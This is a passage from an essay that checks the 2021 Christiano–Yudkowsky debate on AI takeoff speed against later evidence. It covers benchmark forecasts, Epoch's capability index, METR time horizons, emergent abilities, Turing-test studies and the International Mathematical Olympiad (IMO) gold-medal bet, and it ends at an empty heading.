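A gradualist can reply that economic impact is hard to fake, and that Christiano's argument predicts it because whoever can build a system able to take over the world could have earned a fortune from a weaker one shortly before. If that fortune never appears, the argument is flawed. Christiano also cared less about total output than his definition suggests. In the September 21 conversation, he wanted to know whether the industries that make computers, data centres and their inputs would grow explosively, and how much money people would be spending when AI began to improve itself. He said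 he was not really interested in whether human welfare would rise during the transition or only after it. He expected hardware and software, including research, to make up 10 to 20 percent of world output by the time AI began to improve itself.

Yudkowsky, who had partly conceded the point about chip manufacture, said growth would start to feel to him like part of a runaway process if, for example, output rose by only about 10 percent, but because the production of computing power, 2.5 percent of the total, had quadrupled. By this standard, recent spending is a better guide than the growth rate, and it has moved in the direction Christiano predicted.

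*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, without using economic statistics. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, it gives takeoff a probability of about 10 percent of lasting less than three months, 25 percent less than a year, 50 percent less than three years and 80 percent less than ten. The author describes these probabilities as still in flux.

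Because the measure is of what AI *could* do, slow regulators and cautious customers affect it much less. But no statistical office publishes it. Someone has to judge which tasks a system could readily take over, and that requires tests of ability instead of economic accounts.

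## Benchmarks and the passage through the human range

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers that researchers use to compare AI systems. In 2021 the debaters discussed two ways benchmarks might separate their views. Cotra wanted to see whether scores would follow the curve of performance against model size or rise above it. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would take less and less time to go from first competence at a task to beating the best humans, while Christiano expected this to take years. Neither idea led to a bet, but researchers have since collected evidence on both.

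### The forecasts for MATH

Cotra's example was MATH, a set of 12,500 school competition problems that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in March 2021. The best model they tested solved 6.9 percent. Among the few people they also tested, a computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40 percent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90 percent.

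In the log he published with colleagues, Christiano said he would forecast benchmark scores by seeing how fast they improved with model size, estimating how large a model people would pay for, and assuming the relation held. He would also sort the problems by difficulty, because scores on hard problems stay flat for a while and then rise. Yudkowsky said that once a benchmark had two years of data, he would not necessarily predict a break in the trend either.

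In the later discussion published by Christiano and colleagues, he did say in general terms that trends in a single technology often break down, and that trends across several technologies occasionally break upward when someone finds an algorithm as important as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher whose group had helped create MATH, had already arranged a test. In August 2021, a month before the debate, he announced a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Between 60 and 70 people gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks in June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The first results came in a year later.

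| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Recognising images altered to mislead the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The scores on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent intervals. Forecasters had expected a MATH score of about 52 percent in 2025, so the result came nearly three years early. Steinhardt had thought even that forecast surprisingly high. He had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, for a separate estimate, and the group gave only about a one in four chance that the MATH score would exceed 50.3 percent by 2026.

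Prize money averaged only about $20 per forecaster per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be. Neither problem affected Samotsvety, which earned a high hourly rate and could draw any distribution.

Luck affected the size of the miss. The 50.3 percent came from Minerva, a model Google announced on June 30, 2022, the day the question closed. If Google had waited a day, the best score would have been around 7 percent, and the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high. A single reading of a benchmark that moves in large steps is therefore weak evidence of a forecaster's skill.

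### Was it a trend break?

Cotra proposed measuring progress against model size instead of time, and on that measure MATH scores did rise above the earlier trend. Google's earlier model PaLM scored 1.5, 4.4 and 8.8 percent at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). For Minerva, Google trained the same three models further on mathematical text, had them write out their reasoning, and took the most common answer from many attempts. Even with one attempt per problem, the smallest Minerva solved 14.1 percent, more than the largest PaLM, which was 67 times its size.

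Holden Karnofsky's rule counts a year as a trend break if it had four times as much change as any earlier year. The rule can't be applied to 2022 because MATH was too new to have an earlier year for comparison. The following year would not qualify, since the score rose by only about 19 points. If a trend break only has to be a result well outside what the earlier trend suggested, 2022 clearly qualifies, judging by the forecasters' intervals.

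Steinhardt had chosen his four benchmarks before the debate, and they were close to the basket Cotra wanted. Suppose Christiano had given each benchmark a 4 percent chance of breaking upward and Yudkowsky had given each 12 percent, the figures in Christiano's illustration. The chance of at least one break among the four would be 15 percent on Christiano's view and 40 percent on Yudkowsky's, so the jump on MATH would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of about 2.7.

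That probably overstates the evidence. Neither man gave those probabilities for these benchmarks, and Christiano expects large jumps in areas where few people have worked. MATH covered such an area in 2021. When Steinhardt's group released it, at least one person called it pointless because it was so far beyond existing models. Christiano had also limited his surprise to tasks that look as if they should have a lot of economic value, which competition problems hardly do.

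Progress in the next year looked more like his picture. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports a score of 69.6 percent by June 2023, slightly below the middle of Steinhardt's own forecast. OpenAI reached that score with a version of GPT-4 trained further on mathematics and step-by-step solutions. Steinhardt had listed most of the sources of improvement beforehand, though he forgot that larger models would also train on more data. Within weeks, a system that could run computer code scored 84.3 percent. The forecast rules excluded it because a program can solve some competition problems by trying every possible answer.

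The contest also bears on Christiano's claim that he could beat superforecasters on machine learning. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters initially gave only a 5 percent chance that MATH scores would exceed 55 percent in 2024. They had missed Minerva, and a model passed that mark a year early. AI specialists in the same tournament did better, although some may have heard about Minerva in time. This supports Christiano's claim, but for the reason he called boring, which is that people who know the field forecast it better.

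### How long does the human range take?

Yudkowsky held his prediction about shrinking times weakly, with much less certainty than his views about the end. He said Go programs had gone from challenging strong professionals to beating world champions in about a year, that chess had taken significantly longer, and that "these slides are getting steeper as we get closer to the end."

Christiano was eager to bet with Yudkowsky, but they first needed a way to measure how fast AI passes through the human range. He suggested timing how long AI takes to go from the top 10,000 players to the top ten in chess, or from work that an engineer on $50,000 a year can do to work that needs one on $500,000. Yudkowsky thought this would favour him. He expected the remaining step to be "pretty darned short" once AI had replaced most programmers at the lower salary. He expected much the same for welders, except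 that regulators would probably not let AI weld. Christiano replied that machines already do nearly all welding. Cotra suggested using a benchmark instead of wages, and Christiano agreed, provided they could mark various human levels on it.

Christiano then said that programs had taken decades to go from strong amateur to best human in both chess and Go, and that he expected the tasks they were now discussing to take years. His figure for Go doesn't fit his own account, in which the best programs of 2012 were already strong amateurs, at 4 or 5 amateur dan. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol only four years later. The table compares Go with chess and MATH.

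| Task | Starting level | Finishing level | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Master, 1983 (Belle) | World champion, 1997 (Deep Blue) | 14 years |
| Go | Amateur 4 to 5 dan, 2012 | World-class professional, 2016 (AlphaGo) | 4 years |
| MATH | Doctoral student's 40%, June 2022 (Minerva) | Gold medallist's 90%, September 2024 (OpenAI's o1) | A little over 2 years |

The time taken to cross the human range shrinks, as Yudkowsky predicted, but the crossing on MATH still took years, as Christiano predicted, so it gives little reason to prefer either view. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and the result depends heavily on the endpoints chosen. Go took thirty years if the range starts at human beginners. On MATH, the human levels are the scores of two individuals, and even the higher score is far from the limit of human mathematics.

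Shulman argued that AI had taken decades to cross the human range in many fields where people kept working on the problem. He took this as evidence for the gradualist view because it suggested a smoother change than the rise of modern humans. If AI now crosses that range in two years or less, his argument is much weaker.

The fastest recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that a player has to figure out without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which launched it in 2026, designs its tests so that ordinary people can solve them and current AI cannot. A model caught up before the end of the year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives Astra's score as 99.9 percent. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize says there that Astra beat the human baseline for efficient use of actions on 96 percent of levels, and calls this a real leap.

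In 2021 Cotra described a similar case as the kind of upward break that Yudkowsky expected more often than she and Christiano did. She imagined a small model that had learned how to learn video games and then mastered a new one with a couple of hours of experience. Astra's result doesn't quite match her example because Astra is a frontier model, and the human baseline is ordinary players rather than the best. But the passage through the human range took less than a year, which is shorter than Christiano's "years", so this case is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

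### A jump or a faster trend?

Individual benchmarks become less useful for measuring progress as scores approach 100 percent. A May 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math* argued that a new test could no longer be all of the following: text-only, short, easy to grade, and beyond AI but within reach of human experts. Tracking progress over several years therefore requires a way to combine many benchmarks.

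Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for this purpose. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, it draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and needs at least four scores for each model. The method resembles the scoring of school exams in which pupils answer different questions. Each model has an ability θ. Each benchmark has a difficulty *b* and a steepness *a*, which measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is

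1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it. With a steepness of one, a model two units above that difficulty scores 88 percent. Fitting the abilities and difficulties to all known scores puts models on the same scale even if they have no benchmarks in common. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

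Epoch AI fits two straight lines to the record-setting models. The first covers ordinary language models and rises 6 points a year. The second starts in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1 models, the first *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. This line rises 14 points a year.

In 2024, the index could have jumped or started to rise faster. A jump would lift it at once and leave its later pace unchanged, while a faster trend would start from the same level as the old one and move further above it over time. The next table shows the gain from a starting point of zero, with a jump of 5 points and the two slopes that Epoch AI found.

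| Time since the change | Old trend | Jump only | Faster trend only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 months | 3 | 8 | 7 | 12 |
| 2 years | 12 | 17 | 28 | 33 |

After six months, the jump and the faster trend are only one point apart, too close to distinguish from a few model releases, but after two years the difference is obvious.

The data fit the last column. On September 12, 2024, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for other models at about 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. AI Impacts counted only jumps of at least ten years of progress, so the arrival of reasoning models falls far short of its threshold. The change in slope mattered more than the jump, since by mid-September 2026 the reasoning line was about 33 points above its starting level.

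Scores have since risen above the trend, and the curve may have steepened again. In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. The trend fitted two months earlier implied about 168, with a 90 percent interval that ended at almost exactly 174. The model was about five months ahead of that trend and more than four years ahead of the trend from before reasoning models, though nearly all of the four-year lead had built up gradually.

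The choice of units, which caused much of the trouble over Go, matters less here. Any smooth change of scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after a given moment by the same factor, so a sudden 2.3-fold increase in pace remains 2.3-fold. Rescaling can hide gradual acceleration, but not a sudden change in slope or a jump.

It is harder to tell whether the trend really broke in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date. The researchers fitted each curve to earlier data and checked how well it predicted later data. Two separate lines did best overall on three of four measures (the ECI, a mathematics index, and METR's time horizons on software tasks). But on each measure, several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data cannot firmly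 distinguish a break in 2024 from an acceleration that was under way all along.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It asks models to solve unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools. Its data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect. The researchers also warn that their other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics. Those fields are easy to train on because computers can check answers automatically, and progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

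The simultaneous upward break on several measures resembles what Yudkowsky said would occasionally happen, and it came just within three years of Cotra's proposal. By her standard of performance against model size, reasoning models are also a break, because even the small o1-mini scored seven points higher on the index than OpenAI's much more general GPT-4o. But reasoning models use more computing power on each answer, so the break would look smaller on a graph of performance against total compute. The jump itself was also modest, and the faster progress that followed came in many steps from several competing companies, as Christiano would expect. The episode supports Yudkowsky's forecast of broken trends more than his forecast of how AI crosses a threshold.

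### METR's time horizons

The index shows that models are improving but not what they can do at a given score. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, uses a unit with a more obvious meaning. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The *50 percent time horizon* is the task length, in human time, at which that predicted chance is 50 percent.

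The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length, so the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

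METR's original data, published in March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019, or growing 3.3 times a year. An exponential fitted the data better than a straight line or a hyperbola. In January 2026, METR published a revised version with more long tasks, which put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, or growth of nearly seven times a year. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that growth has been even faster since 2024, but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies have been rapidly increasing the share of compute they use for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and that this share can't keep growing so fast.

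These estimates are least certain at the frontier. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the team had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was still 2.3 times the central estimate. The trend also depends somewhat on which tasks the suite includes.

People who knew these trends well still forecast too little progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* recounts a January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, which was already more than the long-run trend implied. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that by early March the forecast seemed clearly too conservative. Doubling every 131 days from 12 hours in February would give roughly 60 hours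 by December. METR cannot confirm such a figure with its current tasks, and it has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* provides a partial check by applying the same idea to WeirdML, with a language model estimating how long the tasks would take people. The horizon rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling roughly every five months. It doubled about every four months up to the first reasoning model in the series and about every six and a half months after that. This agrees with Epoch AI's finding of no acceleration on WeirdML, though the margins of error are wide.

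A steady exponential fits the gradualist view, but Yudkowsky would ask what the graph measures. In 2021 he cited a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which extrapolated the price of computing power. Moravec estimated that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough computing power for a humanlike mind before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030. Yudkowsky thought Moravec had forecast computing hardware very well but that everything he derived from the forecast was wrong. Christiano read the book as predicting human-level AI around 2030 or 2040, which could still make Moravec one of the most accurate forecasters of his time. The same price curve supported dates twenty years or more apart, depending on which type of computer was used to set the date.

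Yudkowsky thought some forecasts of this kind could work if people had solid knowledge of what a threshold on the graph corresponded to, and if the threshold was close compared with the length of the existing record. Time horizons meet the second condition better than the first. METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI do every job with an eight-hour day. Its tasks mostly concern software, are tidier than real work, and suit a newcomer with no background knowledge. No one has shown which horizon, if any, corresponds to AI that can take over AI research.

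### Smooth scores and sudden abilities

During the debate, Yudkowsky asked how anyone would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether the measure would capture the qualitative change that many people felt. Researchers soon began arguing about a more precise version of this question. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not predict it. They collected dozens of examples, including multi-digit arithmetic, in which models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply.

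*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, 2023) argues that sudden jumps in benchmark scores often come from the scoring method. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts as correct only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3 percent. At 80 percent per digit it scores 33 percent, and at 95 percent it scores 77 percent. Accuracy per digit can therefore rise steadily while the test score stays near zero and then climbs steeply.

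They tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sharp rise became a smooth one. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, the smaller models did slightly better than chance. They also found that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing types of scoring, and they produced similar leaps in image models by choosing a strict enough measure.

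Their result explained many of the leaps, but not all. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) plotted performance against how well a model predicts text instead of against its size. On some tasks, models scored no better than chance until their predictions reached a certain quality, and then improved. This happened even when the scoring gave partial credit. In 2025 Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting values. On some tasks, most copies either learned the skill or failed to. The chance of learning it rose steadily with model size, so a smooth change in the odds could look like a sudden leap from one model to the next.

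Researchers have also had some success predicting such leaps. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found that training a small model on examples of a task makes the ability appear at a smaller size than usual. On some tasks, they could use this to predict when the ability would appear in ordinary models trained with up to four times as much compute. The dispute has therefore narrowed. Strict scoring accounts for many reported leaps, but some thresholds remain when the scoring changes, and a few of those can be predicted from models trained with somewhat less compute.

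Christiano and Yudkowsky can both use these findings to support their views. Christiano had already allowed for hard problems on which scores stay flat and then climb, and Schaeffer's team showed that there is often a smooth quantity underneath. But four correct digits out of five don't help a customer who needs a correct number, and an AI would likewise get no benefit from a partly correct plan to escape human control. A smooth underlying measure provides warning only if people choose it beforehand and know what level it must reach before the ability appears. Yudkowsky made this complaint about trend lines, and the mirage result does not resolve it.

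### The Turing test

Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed an older measure of human-level ability, the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. Cotra pointed out in 2021 that casual chatbots could probably already fool someone for a few minutes. Christiano had in mind a harder version with repeated attempts, in which the judge and the human competitor would both be perhaps two standard deviations above average at the task. Neither he nor Yudkowsky expected AI to pass that version before the world had become very strange.

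The best-known result since then comes from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (March 2025). The judges, who were students and paid online participants, each chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then decided which was the person. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person.

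GPT-4.5 achieved that result only when instructed to play a young, introverted person who knew internet slang. Without those instructions, judges took it for the human 36 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Most judges relied on small talk, but those who said something strange or tried known tricks for derailing chatbots did better. Practised judges would presumably use those methods from the start.

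Sharon Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result in *The Imitation Game According to Turing* (2025), using an older model, GPT-4 Turbo. They followed Alan Turing's original description more closely and set no time limit, and all but one participant identified the machine. The model, instructions and time allowed all differed from Jones and Bergen's, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the different result. Neither study used judges selected for their skill, so neither shows that AI has passed the test Christiano described.

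Christiano also proposed an easier test, in which a person talks to the AI for an hour and judges only whether it is as smart as a human. Yudkowsky thought "GPT-6 or its kin" might pass, though more by fooling people than by being smart. His guess about the model seems, if anything, too cautious, but his explanation has held up less well. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, which a model cannot solve by fooling an examiner.

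Christiano ruled out an AI that could pass a competent Turing test without being economically valuable. More generally, he said that AI that looked really smart but added little value would make him suspect he was in Yudkowsky's world. GPT-4.5 partly fits that description, because it passed the five-minute version of the test while world economic growth was still on its old path. But OpenAI, which made it, was already earning billions of dollars a year from its models.

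## Mathematics: the Olympiad bet and the Riemann hypothesis

Christiano and Yudkowsky recorded one bet, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to write proofs for three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42, and about one in twelve contestants wins a gold medal. The problems need little more than school mathematics, but the harder ones require an idea that most contestants don't find. Researchers had already set up the IMO Grand Challenge, a challenge to build an AI that can win gold.

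### From 1 percent to 8 percent

In LessWrong comments in November 2021, Yudkowsky suspected that he was more optimistic than Christiano about AI that proves theorems, as a source of amazing demonstrations if not of profit. He thought the field might be missing one key trick, as Go had been until someone combined neural networks with tree search. He said he would not be at all surprised by shocking headlines about theorem-proving in 2023, followed by Olympiad gold in 2024.

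Christiano intended to extrapolate roughly linearly from the results of early theorem-proving models. He thought Olympiad gold was significantly more than five years away. Almost without thinking, he gave a median guess that in five years automated solvers would manage 10 percent of the problems on the Olympiad's shortlist, excluding geometry and a type of inequality that computers find easy. He put the probability of gold by 2024 at about 1 percent, soon raised it to perhaps 2 percent, and put the probability by the end of 2025 at less than 4 percent.

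Christiano had been at the Olympiad in 2008 and remembered gold as usually requiring five complete solutions. When he looked at some past contests, he found that four had been enough in more years than he had thought, and he no longer thought gold was impossible for a lucky program in a year like 2012 or 2015. He raised his probability to 8 percent for an AI winning gold at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and gave a 4 percent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of them.

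Yudkowsky spent less time on his number. When a reader mentioned that Metaculus gave the grand challenge about an 8 percent chance by 2025, he replied that his own probability was at least 16 percent. He later described this as hearing the Metaculus figure and doubling it. Christiano's research had brought him to the same 8 percent, so Yudkowsky was in effect betting against the Metaculus consensus. If Christiano had stayed below 4 percent, a gold medal would have earned Yudkowsky more than two bits of credit instead of one.

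Yudkowsky also asked how far ahead Christiano could confidently rule such things out. He complained that AI sceptics keep saying something will not happen for five or ten years, are right for a while, and are still saying it two years before it happens. In his experience, nobody could rule out much more than about two years ahead, except in the easiest cases. Christiano replied that it depends on how long and robust the extrapolated trend is. Four years felt fairly short to him, but he had almost no trend for theorem-proving. He also expected that a laboratory could multiply the compute many times because so few people had invested in the field.

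### The terms and the credit

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out the bet in February 2022, just after OpenAI announced that it had solved some Olympiad-level problems. Yudkowsky would win if, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's contest could get a gold medal within contestants' time limits. The IMO Grand Challenge also required the AI to be open source, but neither man cared about that. Silver or bronze would earn Yudkowsky nothing. Christiano thought those results much more likely than gold, perhaps 20 percent, and said they would not change his mind about anything.

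Each day's last problem, number 3 or number 6, is normally its hardest. Christiano defined the hardest problem overall as problem 6, with two exceptions. He would use problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, which computers can often solve by brute calculation, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (counting and arranging things) and problem 6 was algebra. He expected one-off combinatorics puzzles to be the hardest for machines.

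Readers criticised both probabilities. A juror from a similar contest, the Romanian Master of Mathematics, thought winning gold was much easier for an AI than solving the hardest problem. He wrote that a specialised program might have scored 35 points in 2015 by solving the five easiest problems, without being remotely able to solve the sixth. Another reader warned that the officially hardest problem might happen to suit a machine. Problem 3 in 2005, for example, was an inequality that a standard algebraic tool can prove in one line. Christiano accepted this. He guessed a 10 percent chance that such an inequality would be in the hardest slot at one of the four contests, and a 50 percent chance that a serious attempt would then solve it. Together these give 5 percent, more than the 4 percent he had published.

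After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16 percent, against his own 8 percent. Yudkowsky would then gain log₂(16/8), or one bit of credit, if an AI won a gold medal. Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or 0.13 bits, if four contests passed without one, and he rounded this to an eighth. Suppose each man starts with 1,000 points of credibility. If an AI wins gold, Christiano hands over 333 points, and Yudkowsky ends up with twice as many as Christiano. If no AI does, Yudkowsky hands over about 45. Each man expects to gain about 15 points by his own probabilities, so the bet is fair despite the unequal stakes.

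One reader thought that doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too large an update on a question neither man had studied much, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano agreed that an observer might reasonably update less. He wrote that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, and that their broader models might be better or worse than those guesses. He was also uneasy about which of them was the contrarian, since another commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16 percent. If so, someone could have won the bet without believing in a discontinuity.

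Christiano said in advance that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to perhaps 40 percent (doubling the odds) and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent (multiplying the odds by 2.3). An AI winning gold would suggest to him that takeoff is limited by engineering effort and social facts rather than by slow, smooth improvement as models grow. But he also thought the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. It would reveal little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem-proving, or about investment before takeoff, because theorem-proving has little economic value.

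### Silver, gold and a perfect score

No AI won a medal in 2022 or 2023. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four of that year's six problems. They scored 28 points, one short of gold. People had translated the problems into formal language for the systems, and some solutions took up to three days.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal standard on the Olympiad in July 2025. Each company's language model read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary English, within the official time limit. Each model solved five problems completely and failed the sixth. Three former Olympiad medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, and the contest's own graders marked Google DeepMind's. A year later, AFP reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores on the 2026 contest.

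| Contest | Best AI score announced | Gold cutoff | Hardest problem under Christiano's rule | Did an AI solve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 28 | 29 | Problem 3 | No |
| 2025 | 35 | 35 | Problem 6 | No |
| 2026 | 42 | – | Outside the bet | Yes |

The scores rose by one full problem a year, but three points from different companies' systems, on contests of varying difficulty, are weak evidence for a smooth trend or any other curve. A forecaster in 2021 also had none of these scores to extrapolate from.

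Christiano's 4 percent event did not happen. The 2024 contest fell under his second exception, with combinatorics as problem 3 and algebra as problem 6, so his rule selected problem 3, which Google DeepMind's systems could not solve. They solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed. If Christiano had named problem 6 instead, he would have had to rely on the time limit to say the event had not happened. In 2025 problem 6 was combinatorics, and both companies' models failed it. Yudkowsky had given no probability for the hardest problem, so the result does not count in favor of either man. But all three problems that the leading systems failed to solve in those two years were combinatorics, so Christiano was right about which kind would be hardest for machines.

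### Did Yudkowsky win?

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained when he would concede. He did so in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a Manifold prediction market due to resolve in Yudkowsky's favour if either man acknowledged the result. The AI could write its proofs formally or in ordinary language, but each proof had to be completely correct, because the grand challenge allows no partial credit. The AI had four and a half hours for each day's problems and could generate many candidate proofs as long as it chose one itself. The company could not adjust the system after seeing the problems, or run a hundred systems and report the best one.

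Christiano had the most trouble with the deadline. Yudkowsky had talked about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, possibly demonstrated on past Olympiad problems the AI had never seen, while Christiano had forecast an AI built before the contest. Christiano said he would have given 10 percent instead of 8 if companies could keep trying the 2025 problems until December, and much more if they could attempt any past contest at any time. He asked Yudkowsky how he would judge the bet.

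That question no longer matters, because the gold medals came within the stricter deadline. OpenAI announced its result three days after the second exam, and Google DeepMind announced its result two days later. Christiano had promised to give a company the benefit of the doubt about last-minute changes if it announced within a week. He had also said he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. Five complete solutions were worth 35 points, exactly the gold cutoff, so gold did not require partial credit.

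Readers of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* at first disagreed about whether OpenAI's result met the terms, though the market had jumped to 93 percent. A later comment reports that the market resolved yes, "with Paul confirming". Yudkowsky therefore won the bet and its one bit of credit.

Epoch AI argued that the 2025 contest had taught people little about what AI could do in mathematics. Five of the problems were fairly easy by Olympiad standards and the sixth was very hard. A considerably stronger system would probably have solved the same five problems as one that was barely good enough. A more even spread of difficulty could have distinguished them.

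Yudkowsky still keeps his bit, because both men were forecasting the best result from four contests and had to allow for the chance of a convenient set of problems. Christiano had done so explicitly when he raised his probability to 8 percent. But Epoch AI's argument weakens the case for drawing broader conclusions about AI from a gold medal, including the case for the larger changes of mind that Christiano had promised.

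The way AI reached gold also weakens that step. Christiano had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would get lucky in a year with a low gold cutoff. Instead, language models from two large, competing laboratories reached gold in 2025, one year after a silver-level result, and they relied on longer reasoning and more compute. That looks more like steady improvement than one hidden trick, although the improvement was much faster than Christiano had expected.

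Before the contest, he wrote on the Manifold page that his early, very low estimates came from overestimating how hard problems are in a field he knew, and that he had corrected them within a week without seeing any new AI results. But he added that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, which is roughly what an 8 percent forecast implies if the event then happens. He made a larger error in his quick guess about the shortlist, where he expected solvers to manage 10 percent of most kinds of problem by late 2026. By July of that year, systems were solving entire contests. This error also depends less on the luck of a single year than the one in his bet.

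### The Riemann hypothesis in the 2021 debate

Two months before the Olympiad exchange, the two men had discussed a much harder piece of mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For complex numbers *s* with a real part greater than 1, the function is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to other values. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to *x* never differs from a simple formula by much more than the square root of *x*.

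In the log by Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky suggested that a proof had no place in Christiano's story of AI because it would earn hardly any money. In Yudkowsky's own story, one event could simply lead to another. For example, a stunning machine proof might persuade Jeff Bezos to spend $50 billion on a successor model, and that model might end the world.

Christiano gave one chance in three that the Riemann hypothesis would have an automated proof before the world economy had sustained growth of 7 percent a year. He supposed that Yudkowsky would say more than 90 percent, which would make the question quite informative. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying he was confident that such growth would not come before the end of the world, but much less confident that a proof would. He put the chance of a proof before the end at perhaps 65 percent if the end was fairly distant, and 40 percent if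 it came within about five years. He reasoned that the faster everything happened, the less likely it was that anyone would get around to this problem or announce the result.

He also worried that the problem might be "unfairly targetable", meaning that existing methods might suit it even if large algorithmic gaps still separated them from human-level AI. That possibility made the example attractive to him as a bet, because he suspected that a proof might come a year or two before the end, while there was still time to claim the credit. But it also made a proof less useful as a sign of what would follow.

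Yudkowsky had hoped for a lower figure from Christiano. He asked whether Christiano would at least agree that a proof before an AI-driven boom sounded more like the Eliezerverse than the Paulverse. Christiano did not find that order of events very surprising. He thought formal mathematics would come around the middle of the sequence of useful things AI might do, or perhaps earlier, because it resembles board games and an obvious approach already seemed to be working. He also expected AI to have come a long way by the time growth reached 7 percent, which left plenty of time for a proof first.

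### The proof of November 2026

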